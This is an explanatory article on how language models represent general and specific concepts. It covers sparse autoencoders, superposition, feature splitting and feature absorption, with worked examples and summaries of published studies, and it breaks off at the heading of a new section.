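# How language models represent general and specific concepts: feature splitting and concept hierarchies

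## Features, dictionaries and what it means for one concept to contain another

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Interpretability researchers study how the network computes these probabilities, including how it represents general and specific concepts. Every dog is a canine and every canine is an animal, and a model that writes competently about dogs must have all three concepts available in some form. It might store "dog" separately from "animal", build one from the other, or organize them in a way unlike any human taxonomy.

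Much of the evidence comes from the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal states into simpler components. When researchers give this tool more components, several narrower ones often replace a single broad one, an effect known as feature splitting. The result looks like a hierarchy of concepts, but researchers disagree about whether it is one, and about whether it is a property of the model, the tool or the language the model learned from.

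### Activation vectors and features

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token's state is a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector is also a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per number. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activation vectors hold 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

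A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of the term in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structures might learn a chemical regularity that nobody has a concept for yet. They wrote with the third in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

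Most work on the subject adds an assumption about format: each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector $x$ is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength with which that feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect it. A layer is mostly a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction at once, while a more tangled code would take several layers to undo.

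Suppose, then, that a model represents three animals as follows:

- dog = animal + canine + dog-specific part
- wolf = animal + canine + wolf-specific part
- eagle = animal + bird + eagle-specific part

There are six distinct parts here. Let each be a vector of length 1, at right angles to the other five. The dot product of a part with itself is then 1, and with any other part it is 0. Dog and wolf have two parts in common, so their dot product is 2. The dot product of dog with itself is 3, which makes its length $\sqrt{3}$, and the same holds for the other two animals. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle:

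$$\cos(\text{dog}, \text{wolf}) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}\cdot\sqrt{3}} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \cos(\text{dog}, \text{eagle}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}\cdot\sqrt{3}} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Dog is also closer to wolf than to eagle. Subtracting wolf from dog cancels everything except the part specific to each animal, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting eagle from dog leaves four parts, so the distance is 2.

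In this construction, concepts that are close in the taxonomy have vectors that are close in the space by design. However, close vectors are not enough to infer a shared place in a taxonomy. Two real activation vectors with a measured cosine of 2/3 may share an "animal" part and a "canine" part, but many other arrangements that contain neither part would give the same cosine.

### Superposition

A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. They do this with directions that are almost orthogonal, whose possible number grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, a readout for one feature also picks up a little of any neighbouring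 feature that is present, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features rarely occur together and interference does little harm.

"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

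*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a way to store two features in a single number by adding 1 if the first is present and subtracting 1 if the second is. A positive result indicates the first feature and a negative result the second. The code fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in 10,000.

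Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were the original motive for the idea of superposition. But Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two orthogonal features by 45 degrees makes each of two neurons respond to both, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects superposition as the explanation of the best-known early cases. Those came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

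### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to work the directions out from a large sample of vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this by learning to rebuild each vector from a few active units out of a large set. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the form now in general use. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries, into a longer list $z$ with $m$ entries, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

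$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, the SAE's basic unit. To compute it, the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with a learned vector, adds a learned offset (the bias) and applies $\sigma$. $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so leaves most latents inactive. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset.

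The dictionary is the full set of latents and their directions. The researcher chooses the number of latents, $m$. Cunningham and colleagues set $m$ to a multiple of the activation vector's length. For example, doubling a length of 512 gives 1,024 latents. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Training minimises a loss with two terms. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues it is

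$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making fewer latents active.

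The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input; a lower L0 means a sparser code. The classic loss does not penalise L0 directly, because a count changes in whole steps and so has no useful gradient for training. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input, which lets the designer set L0 directly.

The three animals show why the second term matters. One dictionary could hold six latents, one for each part, and another could hold three, one for each whole animal. Both rebuild "dog" exactly, but the first uses three latents active at strength 1, for a penalty of $3\lambda$, while the second uses one active at strength $\sqrt{3}$, for a penalty of about $1.73\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, which has no latent for "animal". With thousands of animals and a limited number of latents,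 the first dictionary could do better, so dictionary size matters as well as sparsity.

Latents and features need separate names because a latent is part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), while a feature is part of the model. Whether a given latent matches a feature has to be checked case by case. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other latents cover apostrophes in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". This does not show that the model itself has three apostrophe features. Shi and colleagues describe a starker case from work by Braun and colleagues, in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of a single direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two.

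### Two definitions of parent and child

A general concept is the parent of a more specific one, its child, if every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent. For example, "canine" is a parent of "dog", and so is the more general "animal". Two children of the same parent, such as "dog" and "wolf" under "canine", are siblings. To test claims about parents and children, researchers have two ways to decide which concepts are related like this.

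One way goes by sets of words. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, assign to each concept $w$ the set $\mathcal{Y}(w)$ of all vocabulary items that have the attribute. A concept $z$ falls under $w$ if

$$\mathcal{Y}(z) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}(w).$$

The word "dog" belongs to the set for "mammal" and to the larger set for "animal". The sets come from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups by "is a kind of" relations. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

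WordNet gives researchers a concept hierarchy, built independently of the model under study, against which to compare the model. It is not strictly a tree, because a concept can have more than one parent. For example, "dog" sits under both "domestic animal" and "canine". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, needed a tree for their tests, so they kept one parent per concept, choosing the parents that made the tree deepest. They also dropped words with more than one sense among their candidates. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the hierarchy researchers compare a model against is partly their own work.

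The other way goes by activity and needs no word list. Latent $p$ counts as a parent of latent $c$ if, whenever $c$ is active, $p$ is active too. In practice researchers ask for this to hold on most inputs, above some threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs where } p \text{ and } c \text{ are both active}}{\text{number of inputs where } c \text{ is active}} > \tau.$$

The measure is directional, as it should be. If a "dog" latent is active on 100 tokens and an "animal" latent is active on 97 of those and 5,000 others, the score for animal as the parent of dog is 0.97, while the score for dog as the parent of animal is about 0.02.

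Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this test activation coverage and show that it accepts pairs of latents that share no meaning. One of their latents was active on about 20% of all tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet most of the narrow, interpretable latents scored perfectly as its children. Another latent was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Of three latents that passed as its children, two were narrower time latents and the third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The third passed because the time latent was faintly active on those words and the test counts any activation above zero.

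Cao and colleagues conclude that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child pair. Even "necessary" looks too strong for an ordinary dictionary. In feature absorption, a parent latent stays inactive on some instances of its concept because a child latent already carries the parent's direction, so coverage can fall to zero for a genuine pair of concepts. A pair can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. Neither definition applies to the model's own features, because one describes English vocabulary and the other describes how a dictionary's latents behave.

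### Probes, ablation and steering

Three techniques connect such definitions to the model itself. One is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to detect a labelled concept. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and compares it with a threshold. In the animal example, a probe along the canine direction gives 1 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for eagle. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues note that even untrained networks with random weights make many properties of the input linearly readable. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. In Shi and colleagues' code, which stores two features in one number, no linear readout accounts for more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

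Ablation means removing a component from a model's computation to see how the output changes. Removing the dog-specific part of "dog" would leave animal + canine, which represents a canine of no particular kind. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe latent, the next token whose score fell most was "s", as expected if the latent helps the model complete words like "let's".

Steering means adding a direction to the activation vector, or swapping one direction for another, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses steering on prompts such as "Paris is part of". It subtracts a direction for "part of France", adds one for "part of Germany", and tests whether Germany becomes the more likely continuation.

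They also measured how often the same directions identified the correct parent when used only as a readout. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the readout found the right parent for organisations 93% of the time, while steering succeeded 57% of the time. For research topics, the figures were 52% and 35%. A direction can therefore identify a concept reliably but steer the model much less reliably, so a claim that a model "has" a hierarchy needs to specify whether the hierarchy can be read out or used for steering.

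### Five views of the hierarchy

Researchers have put forward five accounts of why general and specific concepts appear inside language models in the arrangement that they do.

- Larger dictionaries reveal finer parts of the model: a small dictionary lumps narrow features together, and a larger one has room to separate features that the model had all along.
- Splitting comes from the demand for sparsity: *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates on synthetic data that an SAE lowers its loss by folding a parent's direction into the child's latent, and Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, derives how strong the penalty must be before merging parent and child becomes the cheaper code.
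- A specific concept is its general concept plus an orthogonal difference: Park and colleagues prove that this geometry follows if steering towards "animal" leaves the relative odds of "mammal" and "bird" unchanged.
- The hierarchy comes from word statistics: Nava and Wyart argue that words close together in WordNet also occur together more often in text, and that this alone produces the geometry, even in simple word embeddings.
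- Individual neurons already hold the hierarchy: Cammarata describes small networks with one neuron for cars in general and larger ones with many neurons for specific cars, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that a language model's neurons are sparse, describable and predictable enough to study directly, without a dictionary.

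## The view that larger dictionaries reveal finer parts of the model

The term "feature splitting" comes from Anthropic, where Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a series of SAEs on one small language model and compared the resulting dictionaries in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and the SAEs were trained on the outputs of those neurons. The three main dictionaries had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. They were trained with the same sparsity penalty, so that only the size changed. A broad latent in the smallest dictionary often had several narrower counterparts in the larger ones, and Bricken and colleagues suggested that the narrower latents were closer to what the model represents.

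### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 encodes arbitrary data as text, using only letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash. It appears in web pages and emails as long strings that look random. The 512-latent dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of these strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three that together covered the same tokens.

One of the three latents was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both made much the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent did this far less for further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer would normally merge two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit almost never follows a single-digit token.

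The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it activated especially strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This clue led Bricken and colleagues to decode the strings that activated each latent most. Four base64 characters encode three characters of the original data, so they searched each string for the stretch that yielded the most readable text. The top examples for this latent contained stretches of ASCII, the basic character code for English text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents did.

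Researchers found this distinction without looking for it. To train a linear probe for it, they would first have had to think of "base64 that encodes readable text" as a category.

An SAE learns only from activation vectors, so it could in principle pick up patterns in the text that the rest of the model ignores. But the letter and digit latents affect the next token differently, which is evidence against this because the SAE had no access to the model's output during training. Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its latents were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the team could make little sense of the others. So the training text alone does not account for latents like the ASCII one. However, this control concerned latents in general and did not test splitting.

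### The "true features" conjecture

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an SAE would find if its dictionary had unlimited size. Many of these would come in groups of similar features whose directions lie close together. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it covers a whole group with one latent that is less specific than any member. On this account, the 16,384-latent dictionary describes the same model as the 512-latent dictionary, but in more detail.

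The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues spread their features evenly, as in the pentagon, because overlap causes interference. Language models put some features close together, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this is mainly because those features have similar effects on the output. For example, a model might have several features for full stops in different contexts. All of them should predict a space followed by a capital letter, so they can share much of their direction.

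The conjecture also explains a puzzling kind of latent in small dictionaries, which is active on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. Neurons seem unnecessary for such a feature, since the model could learn what usually follows a given token without them. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for P, each active in a different context and with its own effect on the next token. These are more plausible as features the model computes, and the single P latent looks like a blurred version of them.

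If this is right, choosing the correct dictionary size matters less, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a usable summary. But Bricken and colleagues did not claim that the list of features is finite. Some properties may vary continuously, in which case larger dictionaries could keep dividing them indefinitely and there would be no correct number of latents.

### How researchers trace a split

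A researcher has to match latents across dictionaries to claim that one latent has split into several. One method is to match each latent in the larger dictionary to the latent in the smaller dictionary whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own.

For their main example, Bricken and colleagues used a different method that compares activations. Their masked cosine similarity is the cosine similarity between two latents' activations across tokens, using only the tokens on which one of the latents is active. They computed it twice, once using each latent's active tokens, and kept the higher value.

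The masking matters when one latent is much broader than the other. Suppose that a broad latent is active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 50 of those, always at strength 1. The cosine over all tokens is

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{1000}\cdot\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.22,$$

which suggests a weak relationship. Restricted to the narrow latent's 50 tokens, it is 1. Bricken and colleagues drew a link between two latents if the masked value exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold so that the resulting graph would be small enough to draw but still show some of the richness of the splitting. The number of links is therefore partly a matter of presentation. The measure also shares a weakness with activation coverage: a latent that is active on most tokens can score highly with narrow latents that have nothing to do with it.

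They applied the method to technical writing. The 512-latent dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical settings, and the larger dictionaries separated these by subject and by word. For example, they distinguished "the" from "a", which tend to come before slightly different noun phrases. The narrower latents also affected the model's predictions in narrower ways:

| Latent | Dictionary size | Next tokens it makes more likely |
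|---|---|---|
| "the" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| "the" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Latents split from one dictionary to the next, but they also merged, so a narrow latent could have more than one broad predecessor and the links did not form a tree. For example, a latent for "the" in physics should have two predecessors, because it is a special case of both "the" and physics text. The nearest-neighbour method could not have detected this merging, because it assigns exactly one predecessor to every latent and so always produces a tree.

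Bricken and colleagues were surprised by how many latents of this kind they found. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics text. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the SAE combining them because its training favours activating one latent over two. Or the model might have a dedicated feature for the combination. They thought the second explanation was true to some extent, because separate features would simply add their effects: one would favour all words that follow "the", and the other all words common in physics. A dedicated feature allows a sharper prediction. This is a reason for a model to have such features, but it doesn't show that any particular "the" latent corresponds to one.

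### San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended this approach from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activation vectors from the middle of the model.

The smallest dictionary had a latent for San Francisco, which became two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. All of them were close to the original in direction and related to it in meaning. The 34M dictionary had a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its neighbours included latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio.

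Larger dictionaries added new groups of latents as well as splitting existing ones. In the same neighbourhood, the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes. The 1M dictionary had nothing similar there, and even its nearest latents seemed unrelated. The "true features" conjecture can accommodate both patterns if a small dictionary summarises some groups of features and omits others, though calling the whole dictionary a summary then slightly overstates what it covers.

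### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Templeton and colleagues also asked which concepts get a latent of their own. They chose 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they measured how often its name occurred in a sample of text similar to the SAE's training data and checked whether the dictionary had a latent for it. Elements that were named often in the text almost always had a latent, while those named rarely or not at all did not.

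The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting a latent was similar in all four categories. It was slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" latents, those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the 34M dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million alive, so the threshold was a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens. For the 1M dictionary, where only about 2% were dead, it was a little under one per million. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

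They tentatively connect this to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with $N$ latents covers roughly the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covers will have a frequency on the order of $1/N$. Covering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then require on the order of a billion alive latents.

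Even the 34M dictionary lacks latents for many rare things that Sonnet has learned about. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and, for many areas, name tens of streets, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They estimated that finding all of them with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

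The missing boroughs have other possible explanations. The search covered only the five most active latents on the last token of a prompt, so it would have missed a borough latent that ranked sixth. The model may also represent some boroughs as combinations of other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. If Sonnet represents a borough this way, there is no separate feature for a larger dictionary to find.

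### The same pattern in text embeddings

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found feature splitting in these vectors too. They used an OpenAI embedding model on the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Their three main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and they matched latents across dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

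All three astronomy dictionaries had a latent for periodic signals. The largest also had narrower ones, including one for nearly periodic changes in the brightness of blazars, a type of active galaxy. Other latents hardly changed between dictionaries. For example, each dictionary had exactly one latent for O-type stars, and its direction was almost the same in all three.

Some apparent splits were false, because the nearest-neighbour method assigns every latent a predecessor even if it has no real one. In the largest dictionary, two narrower latents seemed to have split from a latent for "luminous blue variables", a type of star. One was for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models, which describe the expansion of the universe, and the other was for Lyman-break galaxies. These topics have little to do with each other, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect they were matched because their acronyms, LBV, LTB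 and LBG, are similar.

They also checked whether the tracing was consistent by matching the smallest dictionary to the largest both directly and through the middle one. Apart from small groups that matched perfectly, the overlap between the two results generally lay between 0 and 0.6. If broad latents had divided cleanly, both routes would have led to the same narrow latents. The mismatch may partly reflect the design, because the larger dictionaries also had more latents active at once (16, 32 and 64). But it means a family tree based on nearest neighbours can depend on which dictionaries the researcher trained. Later work uses more direct tests, such as moving latents from one dictionary to another (stitching) or breaking decoder directions into smaller pieces (meta-SAEs).

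### What the view predicts that its rivals do not

Splitting alone is weak evidence for this view, because requiring sparsity can also produce it. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting from the conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet. The frequency threshold is also weak evidence, because any dictionary that minimises its average error will tend to use its latents on common concepts first.

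The view's distinctive claim is that there is a fixed list of features to find. If so, the number of meaningful latents should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on 64-neuron networks trained on an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features. They gave each latent a weight based on its share of the total activation, so rarely active latents added little to the count. The count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more, but it kept growing at a penalty of 0.01, which they attribute to the SAE cutting single features into spurious pieces. So the count can level off, at least where the task limits the number of features, but nobody knows how many meaningful features a language model has.

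The most developed version of the view comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list of $M$, which they call atoms. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the least common. A dictionary with $m$ latents has too few for the atoms after the $m$th, whose combined frequency is

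$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j.$$

Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting from the common end. The proof requires that the dictionary come reasonably close to the best possible loss and that it allow $K$ active latents per input. The guarantee is also modest. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of $m$, although simulated dictionaries recovered many more.

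The theorem also assumes that any atom can occur without any other, which rules out parents and children. A separate theorem covers families of one parent and two children, and implies that a large enough dictionary has a latent for each of the three, active on the right inputs. In the original conjecture, a broad latent only stands in for a group of narrow features and has no role once each of them has its own latent. Peng and colleagues, however, expect broad latents to remain because they treat the broad concept as a feature itself.

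Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embedding models from Google and Nvidia, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. Few should match this closely if latents simply become narrower as dictionaries grow. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents. As a baseline, the researchers used principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and usually about 1%. This is good evidence that many latents reflect something stable in the embedding models, and a theory based only on the penalty for active latents gives no obvious reason to expect it.

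Their most surprising prediction is that latents for parent concepts should disappear and then return as the dictionary grows. If an SAE has only one latent for canines, it will learn a direction that is mostly "canine", with a little "dog" and a little "wolf", and this latent will be active on both animals. With two latents, the best it can learn is "canine + dog" and "canine + wolf", so no latent covers all canines. With three, it can learn "canine", "dog" and "wolf" separately.

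Peng and colleagues found this pattern with latents for words beginning with "a". In the 512-latent dictionary for Google's model, the "a" latent was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary this fell to 24%, and a separate "ab" latent, whose direction included part of the "a" direction, covered most of those words. In the 131,072-latent dictionary, the figure for the "a" latent rose to 95%, though the dictionary still had an "ab" latent. Latents for such prefixes also became less similar, with the median cosine between them falling from 0.144 in the 32,768-latent dictionary to 0.008 in the 131,072-latent one. Bricken and colleagues had explained clusters of similar latents as true features packed closely together. This result suggests that some clusters exist only because each latent includes a copy of the same parent.

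However, the smaller dictionaries in this experiment also allowed fewer active latents per input (32, compared with 128 in the largest). When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from limiting active latents too strictly, which is close to the rival view. Their results therefore support a stable set of features more than they support the idea that a dictionary reveals those features by splitting. All the results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues propose testing the internal activations of language models next.

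## The view that splitting comes from the demand for sparsity

Bricken and colleagues considered one explanation for latents such as "the" in physics text: the SAE may have combined two separate features of the model so that one latent is active instead of two. Some researchers explain splitting in general this way. They think the demand for few active latents is enough to split broad concepts into narrow ones, even if the model stores the broad concept separately.

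### Why common combinations get latents

Demian Till made an early version of the argument in 2024. As Dorrell (2026) summarises it in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so using one for a combination of features leaves one fewer for everything else. Suppose a model has two common features, A and B, and a rare feature C, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The SAE already has latents for A and B and room for one more. A latent for C would remove most of the error on inputs that contain C, while a latent for "A and B together" would lower the sparsity penalty on inputs that contain both. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the latent for C lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time C occurs, and the combined latent lowers it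 by about 0.056 each time A and B occur together. The combined latent therefore lowers the average loss more if A and B occur together more than about 16 times as often as C occurs.

Some features appear in text much more than 16 times as often as others, so a dictionary could use many latents for common combinations and have none for rare features. This might be another reason the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for many London boroughs.

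### Three latents for two properties

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked through a simple case with two properties, A and B, each of which is either present or absent. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the fractions of inputs that have each property, and $p_{AB}$ the fraction that have both. A dictionary with one latent for A and one for B has

$$L_0 = p_A + p_B.$$

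Another dictionary has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The direction of the "both" latent is the sum of the other two directions, and no input activates more than one latent. Its L0 is

$$L_0 = (p_A - p_{AB}) + (p_B - p_{AB}) + p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}.$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the one with three latents has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. If A and B each occur on 10% of inputs and are independent, L0 falls only from 0.20 to 0.19. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, it falls to 0.12.

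The calculation does not depend on what the properties mean or on whether the model combines them. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a "red triangle" latent could activate in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". This requires only one extra latent, which explains why splitting becomes more common as dictionaries grow.

A dictionary can represent a parent and child concept more sparsely without growing. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example of "animal" and "bird". Since every bird is an animal, "bird only" never occurs, and two latents are enough, one for birds and one for all other animals. This lowers L0 from $p_{\text{animal}} + p_{\text{bird}}$ to $p_{\text{animal}}$.

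### How a child absorbs its parent

This rearrangement is feature absorption: the "animal" latent is silent on birds because the "bird" latent carries the animal direction for it.

The saving is easy to calculate for the usual L1 penalty, which adds up the activations of all latents. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, each of length 1 and at right angles, so that an instance of the child is the vector $p + c$. Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ are each active at strength 1, for an L1 cost of 2. A single latent can instead have the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. Active at strength $\sqrt{2}$, it contributes

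$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c,$$

which is the input exactly. The cost is now $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the error is zero in both cases.

For this to work, the parent latent has to be active on $p$ alone and silent on $p + c$. An encoder vector of $p - c$ achieves this:

$$(p-c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The parent latent's decoder direction is still $p$, so a researcher who looks only at decoder directions would miss the gap. They would also have to check when the latent is active.

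Absorption can also be partial. David Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption*, consider a child latent that takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, leaving the parent latent active at strength $1-\delta$. If decoder directions have length 1, the cost is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, which matters because SAEs train by small steps. The proof by Chanin and colleagues does not fix the length of the decoder directions, so in their version the cost falls to 1, but the conclusion is the same.

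### A toy model with four features

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether training leads to this result. They generated data from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when present. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents, and it recovered all four features when they occurred independently.

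They then made a single change, so that one of the rare features occurred only together with the common feature, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for the common feature kept the correct decoder direction but no longer activated when the rare feature was present. The latent for the rare feature now pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features did not change.

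The dictionary had one latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain this result. The dictionary could have matched the features exactly, but the L1 penalty would have been higher. For the parent and child, the average penalty per input would have been $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$, compared with $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1.41 \approx 0.27$ with absorption.

Absorption was less complete when the data were more varied. When the common feature's strength varied, its latent (the parent latent) was still weakly active alongside the rare feature, at 0.22 when both features had strength 1. It was inactive when the common feature's strength dropped to 0.75. The combined latent contains the two features in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent has to correct for any variation. In another test, the rare feature appeared without the common one in 5% of its occurrences.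 Absorption was weaker, and the parent latent was active at 0.67 when both features were present.

Absorption also occurred in an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Merging two features into one latent leaves room under the limit for another active latent, which improves the reconstruction.

### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

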